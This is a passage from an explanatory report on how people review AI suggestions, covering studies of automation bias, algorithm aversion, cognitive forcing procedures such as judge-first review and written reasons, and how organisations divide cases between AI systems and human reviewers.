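| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-paid jobs. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

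The experiment may be weaker evidence about obvious bias than this suggests. When every recommendation favours the same group, a careless or idiosyncratic choice can only reduce agreement. Some of the 10% who departed from the severe recommendations may have noticed the bias, but others may have had unrelated reasons.

The measure also makes a weak influence look strong. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always took two from one group and one from the other. Because the candidates were equally good, even a slight inclination to follow the AI would determine which group got two places. No choice among them was a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow an AI that preferred a clearly worse candidate.

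The bias is still a serious problem for an employer, because the organisation invites far more people from one group even though each reviewer can defend every decision. According to the University of Washington, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said in one survey that they reject nobody without human review. Reviewing applications individually would probably miss this bias, but counting decisions by group would reveal it. An organisation could look for similar patterns in repairs, such as a system that always cuts power to the same district.

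Neither experience nor scepticism clearly protected people from being influenced by the AI's recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, previous hiring experience made no measurable difference, although most participants had little of it. People who later described the recommendations as poor still changed their choices. When recommendations for well-paid jobs were severely biased against white candidates, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI.

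Half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés. This test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people connect racial groups with high or low status. The University of Washington reports that bias fell by 13% among people who took the test first. Wilson and colleagues found that the order of the tasks mattered overall, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant. The test is therefore a possible remedy that needs further study.

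### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers might also choose what to override according to their own prejudices, following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three Dutch experiments, participants used predictions of teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert.

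The first experiment, with 605 participants, tested whether people would stick to a prediction when other evidence contradicted it. Participants followed the prediction no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that this gave no evidence of automation bias, but people may have followed both sources too much.

In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. If this result is right, human review can add discrimination to an unbiased system, because reviewers correct its mistakes about some people more often than its mistakes about others.

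The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Civil servants might also behave differently from the public at any time, or the earlier result might have been due to chance. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because both the participants and the timing changed.

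The hiring experiment provides little evidence of selective adherence. Participants followed severe recommendations about as often when the recommendations matched racial stereotypes about status (90% for well-paid jobs and 86% for low-paid ones) as when they contradicted them (91% and 85%). But without AI, these participants had shown no racial preference in hiring for well-paid jobs, so they may have had little prejudice for the recommendations to reinforce.

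The same mechanism could operate without social prejudice. An engineer who believes one supplier's servers are unreliable might approve every proposal to replace them and question every proposal to repair them. It is an open question whether reviewers of technical fixes do this.

### Giving up on an algorithm after it makes a mistake

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey made the best-known argument against more overriding in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked people to make forecasts, such as using admissions data to predict how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Some had first seen the model's forecasts and the real results, so they knew it made mistakes.

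In the first experiment, about two thirds of the participants who had not seen the model at work chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the people, but even participants who had watched it outperform a human forecaster tended to reject it. They seem to have forgiven a person's mistakes more easily than the model's.

Dietvorst and colleagues found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). When participants had to accept a model's forecasts of students' test scores unchanged, only about a third chose to use the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points, about three quarters did. In a later experiment, about as many people chose the model when the limit was two points as when it was ten. Participants who could make small changes forecast better because they used the model more.

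A right to override can improve results even if most individual overrides make them worse. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, a reviewer's small changes reduce that to 78%, and the reviewer working alone would be right 65% of the time. If the reviewer would otherwise refuse to use the system, the right to make small changes raises accuracy by 13 percentage points. Limiting the size of a change is easy when the output is a number, such as a forecast or a power level, but a reviewer can't adjust a software patch by a percentage.

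Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes two possible causes of aversion. People may believe an algorithm is less capable, or they may dislike choosing an algorithm whatever its ability. A good track record could correct the belief, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the dislike.

Dietvorst's models were simple statistical formulas that offered no explanations or conversation. Participants also accepted or refused a whole series of forecasts, whereas a reviewer judges one suggestion at a time. In more recent experiments with language models, people have more often accepted too much. For example, most participants who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer in their first conversation. Aversion may still return after a visible failure, and a reviewer who sees a proposed fix bring down a website might then reject many good ones.

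### When the machine is better than the reviewer

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person to a more accurate AI tended to make the results worse. This is expected, because someone reviewing a strong system has few errors to correct and many correct answers they could wrongly override. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, where people choose between options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed signs of a gain, but far fewer of these were studied.

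An average over so many experiments can hide well-designed human-AI combinations that work. It is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because most of the experiments measured average performance. The studies appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the systems were much weaker than current ones. As models outperform people at more tasks, a larger share of reviews will fall into the group where Vaccaro and colleagues found losses, unless reviewers change how they work.

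Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same scan. A grid plan and the operator's check of it can likewise rest on the same forecast. A better model would not correct either of the radiologists' mistakes, and underweighting its predictions does more harm as the model improves.

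In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Yale economist Ali Merali tested what happens as models become stronger. More than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts did tasks from their professions. Some worked alone, and the others used one of 13 language models of different sizes and ages through a chatbot. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay from $15 to $30.

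For written and analytical tasks, Merali also had the same kind of graders mark answers that the models produced by themselves.

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0–6.0 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

The models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but the grades of people who used the models did not rise. People improved the weaker models' work, but ended up with worse work than the strongest models produced alone. Human involvement erased the gains in quality from better models, though each year of progress in the models still cut the time per task by about 8%.

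The accuracy of a reviewer's final answers is independent of the accuracy of the system's suggestions only when *f* + *s* = 1, where *f* is the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of right ones the reviewer spoils. For example, a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong suggestions and spoils half of the right ones ends up with 50% accuracy, whatever the system's accuracy is.

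But Merali's participants had to question the chatbot themselves rather than approve or change a finished answer, so some may have written poor prompts or used only part of a good answer. They also gave up money, because the strongest models' own answers would on average have earned the bonus. This suggests that they either did not know how good those answers were or never obtained them. Merali suspects that people stop once the work seems good enough.

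An approval screen would avoid the problem of poor prompts, because the reviewer receives the system's full proposal, but reviewers could still make a good proposal worse. The experiment covered models available up to 2025, without the tools that current agents use. If the pattern holds, stronger models would widen the gap between what the AI can do and what people submit.

The pattern is not universal. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, describes an experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in computing power raised the grades of the assisted work by 0.18 standard deviations. Translators can compare each sentence with the original, which may help them recognise a good suggestion and leave it alone, but Merali's experiments did not test this explanation.

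### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

The strongest evidence for overriding comes from a task on which people were better than the AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The title refers to AI's uneven abilities, since it can do one task well and fail at another that seems no harder. About half the consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe, and those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers than those without it.

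The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed those details.

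| Group | Right recommendation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training in its use | 60.0% | 26 minutes |

Many consultants who could probably have solved the case alone got it wrong with GPT-4. Those who had watched videos and read documents on how to use it did worst, although the difference between them and the GPT-4 users without this training could be due to chance. The training may have made them more willing to rely on the tool without helping them notice when it had missed something.

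Most consultants who used GPT-4 still got the right answer. GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand when given the case materials, so many of them must have overruled it or guided it to a better answer. Overrides helped here, but there were too few of them.

Experience seems to have helped as well. Across all three groups, consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right, and those who had solved an earlier case without AI were about 11 points more likely. These figures don't show whether experience gave special protection against GPT-4's mistake. In the experiments with skin images, physicians were also less easily misled than lay people, although the two groups did different tasks.

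The two GPT-4 groups had 244 members in total. Two accounts of the persuasion-bombing study give the same number, and that study also used a case about a company's brands, so the two studies probably involved the same consultants. If so, the results partly address Downes's doubt that the case had a single correct answer, because 84.5% of the consultants working without AI found the answer the researchers intended.

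GPT-4 also made wrong recommendations look better. Other consultants and business students, who did not know the right answer, rated each recommendation from 1 to 10 for how clear, coherent and persuasive it was. Recommendations averaged 5.9 without AI and about 7 with it. The researchers estimated that wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7, while right ones written without it scored 6. A manager who approved recommendations by how well they read would therefore have tended to prefer wrong ones written with AI to right ones written without it.

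Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. They tested and revised the brand case in advance until GPT-4 struggled with it, so the result can't show how often AI fails at consulting work. A current model might well connect the interviews with the spreadsheet and solve the case, so the size of the loss probably doesn't apply to current models. But people could make the same mistake with any model that fails on a task they could do themselves. Such tasks are rarer with stronger models, which may make them harder to recognise.

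### Overriding with information the system lacks

The brand case and the radiology experiment suggest that an override is most likely to help when the reviewer has a relevant fact that the model was not given or did not use. In the brand case, GPT-4 failed because it did not use a fact in the interviews. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists improved when they received contextual information about the patient, although the AI's predictions didn't help them on average. When a strong model and its reviewer have the same evidence, the model may interpret it better.

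*The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. Kahn also cites research in which fully AI-made images worked best in advertisements, so the benefit of human involvement varies with the task.

Suppose the reviewer of the 100 suggestions now overrides only after finding a specific fact that the system missed, such as a planned maintenance job, rather than on a general feeling of doubt. The reviewer corrects six of the 20 wrong suggestions instead of ten, but spoils only one of the 80 right ones instead of 12. Accuracy rises to 85%, although the reviewer lets 14 mistakes through instead of ten. If the system were right 98% of the time, a reviewer with the same rates would correct 0.6 wrong suggestions and spoil about 1.2 right ones per hundred, slightly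 lowering accuracy.

At that level, overriding helps on average only if reviewers almost never override a good fix, or if the bad fixes they stop would do much more harm than blocking good ones does.

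## Review procedures that make people judge for themselves

Reviewers are most likely to improve on a suggestion when they have information the system lacks, but someone who reads the suggestion first may never look for that information. Several procedures are meant to prevent this. They require the reviewer to diagnose the fault before seeing the proposed fix, write a reason for accepting it, or read the case against it before approving it. These steps are worth the time only if they raise discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions. A procedure that only makes people accept fewer suggestions of every kind will block good fixes along with bad ones.

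### Answering before seeing the suggestion

In judge-first review, the reviewer examines the fault and records an answer before seeing the machine's suggestion, then decides whether to change the answer. Unlike someone who sees the suggestion first, the reviewer has their own answer to compare it with, so any disagreement is obvious and gives them a reason to look closer.

Judge-first review is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement when someone makes a decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right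 ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then update their answer, they had to click to see the suggestion, or they waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| Arrangement | Right, all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
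|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. These averages imply that people accepted about 72% of right suggestions when they saw them immediately and 67% with a forcing design, so the gap between acceptance of right and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 points to 19. Despite this improvement, people without AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judge-first review to a 30-second wait.

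Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated forcing designs only slightly lower than immediate suggestions, although a common objection to such procedures is that people dislike them. On a five-point scale of willingness to use the system often, the averages were 3.62 and 3.78, a difference that could be chance. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Participants used each design for only 13 meals, and a reviewer who has to answer first dozens of times a day might mind it more.

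Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole answer right 11% of the time with a forcing design and 2% without one. Other people did so 6% of the time with one and 3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing which ingredient to remove, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

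Forcing interventions don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused when people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The interventions failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### When a first answer becomes hard to give up

A reviewer who has committed to an answer may stick to it even when shown a better one. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI, a combination of eight image-recognition networks, also predicted whether each finding was present. Eleven radiologists saw these predictions along with the X-ray, and eight saw them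 only after recording their own answers.

The judge-first group made 10,560 decisions and revised only 70 of them. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they changed it about 5% of the time. Yet the AI was right 94% of the time and the group 90%, taking the majority opinion of an earlier panel of radiologists as correct. Because exactly one of them is right when they disagree on whether a finding is present, these figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

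The radiologists may have been stubborn or reluctant to reopen a form they had just completed. Either way, judging first made them less ready to agree with the AI without making them much better at spotting its mistakes. On the findings where experts seldom disagree, radiologists who saw the AI's verdicts from the start accepted 96% of the right ones and 38% of the wrong ones. Those who answered first accepted 94% and 34%. The gap between the two rates was 58 points in the first group and 60 in the second, a negligible difference with so few radiologists.

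Radiologists who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found the AI less useful. This loses one of the main benefits of answering first, because a disagreement between two fairly accurate judges is a good reason to consult a third. In the dermatology experiments, answering first also left average accuracy about the same, but it improved results when the AI was wrong.

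Judge-first review did not slow the radiologists down. They took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray when they answered first and 152 when they didn't, although individual averages ranged from about one minute to over six. But radiologists examine the X-ray either way, whereas a reviewer who would otherwise approve a patch within seconds has to add a diagnosis. A grid operator with an hour before a line overloads has time for that, but an analyst watching an intruder copy files may not.

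The procedure also assumes that the reviewer can diagnose the fault. Someone who can't should be able to record "I don't know", since a forced guess adds no information and gives them a position to defend.

### Questions about the plan

In a lighter procedure, the reviewer answers a question about the suggestion while it remains in view. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people in Britain and the United States. Participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Judging such a plan resembles judging a repair with several steps, although a poor summary does far less harm than a bad repair.

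One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed". Doing both tasks worked no better than looking for assumptions alone.

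An analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics gave the opposite result. The assumptions group was the least accurate, and its odds of a correct judgement were less than half those of the group without questions. The order of all four groups was exactly reversed, and so was the difference between flawed and sound plans. The adjusted analysis would show this pattern if it had accidentally counted wrong judgements as right ones. Unless someone resolves the conflict, the experiment only weakly supports asking about assumptions.

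Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, even though they accepted more flawed plans with it. An organisation that lets its reviewers choose between the two might therefore get the less effective one.

### A written reason for each decision

Another procedure requires the reviewer to accept or reject each suggestion and write a short reason. Reviewers who have to write down a reason may notice that they don't have one.

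Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a data analysis proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The researchers designed each of the others to contain a specific flaw: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of possible results, or a structure that didn't suit a proposal. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to give a reason each time.

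| Procedure | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Students' ability to tell flawed suggestions from sound ones nearly tripled when they had to give reasons. This is the most encouraging result for any of these procedures, because students rejected many more flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones. Separate decisions alone seem to have made little difference. About 31% of students who had to decide on each suggestion accepted all eight, compared with 32% of a further group who could accept everything at once. Among those who had to give reasons, 16% did.

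Many of the reasons were shallow. Students justified flawed suggestions with phrases such as "stronger evidence" and "it's reasonable", or repeated the AI's claims about benefits. Some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion.

Others rejected a bad suggestion for a reason that would not help them catch the next one. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected solely that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, so they might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their hypothesis. Similarly, if a fix cites a made-up log entry, a reviewer could reject it only because the entry conflicts with their own diagnosis.

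It is therefore unclear why the procedure worked so well. Writing a reason takes time, which students may have used to reread the suggestion. Being asked for a reason may also have made them suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues reasonably argue that suspicion alone would have reduced acceptance of sound suggestions too, but they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending longer on the task.

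The extra time was modest. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 without, a difference of 22 seconds per suggestion. But half of these suggestions were flawed, far more than most reviewers face. If 2% of 1,000 suggestions were wrong and the students' acceptance rates still applied, written reasons would add about six hours and stop about five more of the 20 bad suggestions, which is roughly an hour and a quarter for each one stopped. That could be worthwhile for power-grid repairs but not for changes to a web page. The acceptance rates also might not hold, since a reviewer who has justified hundreds of good fixes may start to paste in the same sentence.

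### The case for and the case against

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits existing beliefs. A reviewer who reads only the case for a fix may look for facts that support it. One remedy is to have the system write the strongest arguments for and against the fix, and leave the decision to the reviewer.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers in five groups of 16 to judge whether difficult factual claims were true. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old and whose own verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people reached the same answer as GPT-3.5, whether or not they had seen its verdict.

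| What people saw | Same answer when GPT-3.5 was right | Same answer when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| GPT-3.5's explanation of its verdict | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| The case for and the case against | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Passages and GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

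Seeing both cases raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Given these changes, showing both cases improves average accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. For a better model, it is worth using only if accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

The procedure failed when GPT-3.5 argued convincingly for the wrong side. For example, one false claim ranked a baseball manager third in all-time wins. The case for the claim repeated this as fact, while the case against it correctly ranked him fifth, and readers had no way to tell which was true. In other instances, GPT-3.5 was supposed to argue for opposite answers but supported the same one in both texts, which readers used as a clue. A stronger model would probably make this mistake less often,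 leaving readers fewer clues.

People who read the Wikipedia passages did at least as well as those who read both cases, and adding GPT-3.5's explanation to the passages did not help significantly. Reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, versus one minute for the explanation alone. The groups were small, but the result supports giving reviewers the underlying evidence rather than more argument.

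*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested showing people opposing arguments in a setting closer to ordinary review, where reviewers know that a model is usually right. The study gave 192 online participants four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-3.5 had got three of the four right. Everyone answered first and then talked with the model. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

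Participants were right 73% of the time with the opposing arguments and 69% without them, which was not a significant difference. Someone who always accepted the model's original answer would have been right 75% of the time. The arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, without measurably reducing it on the others. This is more promising than the earlier trade-off, but it comes from an exploratory analysis in which each person saw only one question the model had got wrong.

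### Research that confirms the machine's answer

People in that experiment could not look anything up and spent about seven minutes on each question. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain who had already done a short version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They recorded a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

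The freelancers each spent about 16 hours on research. They were right 74% of the time without a list and 73% with one, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points on the lists would steer a non-expert in a useful direction, which may explain why the lists didn't help.

Doing research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong, even if they earned a $15 bonus for almost every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirming any part of an answer made people surer of all of it. In the earlier failed website example, a reviewer could make the same mistake after confirming only that memory was nearly full.

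Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their results varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have made the best researchers less accurate and the worst more accurate, though ten people are too few to be sure.

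Participants in both of Recchia's experiments recorded an opinion before they saw the model's answer, but this did not protect them. Most knew little about the subjects, so their first opinions were close to guesses. Recording an answer first may work better if reviewers also look at the evidence before they see the suggestion.

### Disclaimers and highlighted doubts

The least demanding procedures require only the reviewer's attention. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three of them with ordinary advice from GPT-4o. The 400 American participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

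One group received advice that ended with a disclaimer to verify the information because the model might lack the full context. For another group, the researchers coloured the words to which the model had given a low probability, using strong red for those below about 37%. A third group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the recommendation.

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio of right advice accepted to wrong advice accepted. Withholding the answer and highlighting both made people reject more wrong advice, but seemed to make them reject more right advice too. On the bean jars, no measure improved this ratio. The disclaimer's good result therefore comes from only two questions. People also took significantly longer when the answer was withheld.

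All the groups could have done much better. Participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after seeing the advice, which was right half the time. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have scored 62%.

People learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer because it is usually unnecessary, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. It appears under both right and wrong suggestions, so it can't help a reviewer tell them apart. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions.

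Highlighting could in principle direct attention to the weak part of a suggestion. But a word's probability doesn't measure whether the statement is true. A model might give similar probabilities to "restart" and "reboot", which makes no difference to the repair, and a high probability to the name of the wrong server. As with wording matched to a model's confidence, the colours help only if they appear more often on errors than on correct statements.

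### One repair ticket, step by step

Nobody seems to have tested these procedures together on real repairs, but an invented example can show how they might combine. At 10:05, a monitoring system at an online shop reports that 8% of card payments are failing. An AI system attributes the failures to a software release from 09:30 and proposes restoring the previous version. At first, the approval screen shows the engineer on duty only the alert.

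1. **Own diagnosis, two minutes.** The engineer writes that the new release is probably at fault, with a probability of 60%, and that the company processing the payments is the main alternative. The engineer adds a prediction: if the release is the cause, the failures should have started after 09:30 and should affect every type of card.
2. **Evidence, three minutes.** The payment log shows that the first failures occurred at 09:12 and that all of them involve one type of card. Neither fact fits the release.
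3. **Suggestion, one minute.** The screen now shows the AI's proposal. Its rationale points out that the release changed the payment code and that failures rose after 09:30. Both statements are true, but failures rose because the shop gets busier at that time of day.
4. **Written reason, half a minute.** To accept the proposal, the engineer would have to name a fact they had checked that would look different if the diagnosis were wrong. The log contains no such fact in the proposal's favour. The engineer refuses, gives the 09:12 failures as the reason, and sends the affected payments through a backup company.

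The engineer's first guess matched the AI's. If the suggestion had been visible from the start, that agreement would have looked like confirmation, and the engineer might have approved the proposal within a minute. The written prediction mattered because it identified which facts in the log could prove the guess wrong. The form also requires a reason for refusing, because otherwise refusing would be easier than accepting.

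The procedure takes six and a half minutes, five and a half more than reading the proposal and approving it. This estimate allows half a minute for a written reason, slightly more than the students needed. It also assumes that the engineer knows the payment system, can open the log immediately and needs only one test to settle the question. An unfamiliar fault could take an hour to diagnose.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends mostly on the harm done by waiting. Suppose the engineer's time costs $60 an hour, 2% of proposals are wrong, and a bad fix loses the shop $10,000. Suppose also that the procedure stops 24 more of every 100 bad fixes, as written reasons did in the classroom, and blocks no additional good ones. It then prevents an average loss of

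0.02 · 0.24 · $10,000 = $48

per ticket and takes $5.50 worth of the engineer's time. If each minute of delay loses the shop more than about $7.70, the delay uses up the remaining $42.50.

A shop with failing payments could easily lose more than that, so on these figures the full procedure suits preventive repairs and planned changes better. In an emergency, the engineer could read the proposal first and go straight to the log to look for an entry that contradicts it. That would save about two minutes, but the freelancers' research shows how easily people find only supporting evidence once they have seen the machine's answer.

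## How organisations divide, reward and audit review

The engineer with the repair ticket needed six and a half minutes. Four engineers who each spend six hours a day on review could give that much time to about 220 suggestions. If the system proposes 400 a day, they have 3.6 minutes for each, and a better form or a stricter procedure won't give them more time. An organisation has to decide which suggestions people should review, and then find out whether the reviewers catch any problems.

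### Which suggestions should reach a person

Agarwal and colleagues propose a four-step method for this decision in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, their economic study of fact-checking. It requires an AI with calibrated confidence. A developer can recalibrate a model by comparing its past ratings with the right answers.

1. Show people the AI's rating for every case, and record how often they are right at each rating. This gives a curve, *V*(*x*), which is human accuracy when the AI puts the probability at *x*.
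2. Compare the curve with the AI's own accuracy, which is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If the AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, it would call the statement false and be right 80% of the time.
3. Let the AI decide the cases where its own accuracy is higher, and send the rest to people.
4. Use the shape of the curve to decide how much of the rating to show. If the curve bends upwards (is convex), people do better on average with exact ratings than with vaguer ones. If part of it bends the other way, for instance because confident ratings make people stop checking, it can help to hide some of the detail.

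The attraction is that one experiment with exact ratings predicts the results of many other arrangements, so nobody has to try them all.

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. About two thirds were. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. GPT-4o, without web access, rated how likely each statement was to be true. Participants were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When GPT-4o rated a statement at 50%, its rating was no better than a guess, while people were right 62% of the time. When its rating was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied its answer.

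People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when GPT-4o was undecided. The curve still bent upwards, so the lost effort did not outweigh the benefit of exact ratings. The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
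|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people see its rating for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest without ratings | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything, with exact ratings | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with a low, middle or high rating | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, without ratings | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

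Letting the AI alone judge the statements it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with showing people its rating of every statement, and took less than half as much human time. Showing people the AI's ratings for the remaining statements made no measurable difference. Almost all of the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI rather than having both work on the same ones.

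People made poor use of the ratings mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added 0.1. Professional radiologists showed the opposite pattern in earlier work, so the remedy may differ between amateurs and experts.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. It was right 86.4% of the time, and probably more often, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors they examined came from wrong or ambiguous answer keys. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people judged every statement while seeing Sol's ratings, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers did not test anyone with the new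 model, so these estimates combine Sol's ratings with the curve for the 2024 participants.

An organisation would have to adapt the method for AI-proposed repairs. The curve can measure average harm instead of accuracy, which suits repairs better. The method also assumes that people respond only to the stated probability and not to its wording, and the participants saw only numbers. Rationales and tone change what people accept, so the organisation would need to measure the curve on the screen its reviewers use, and again after a redesign.

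### Fixed rules before human review

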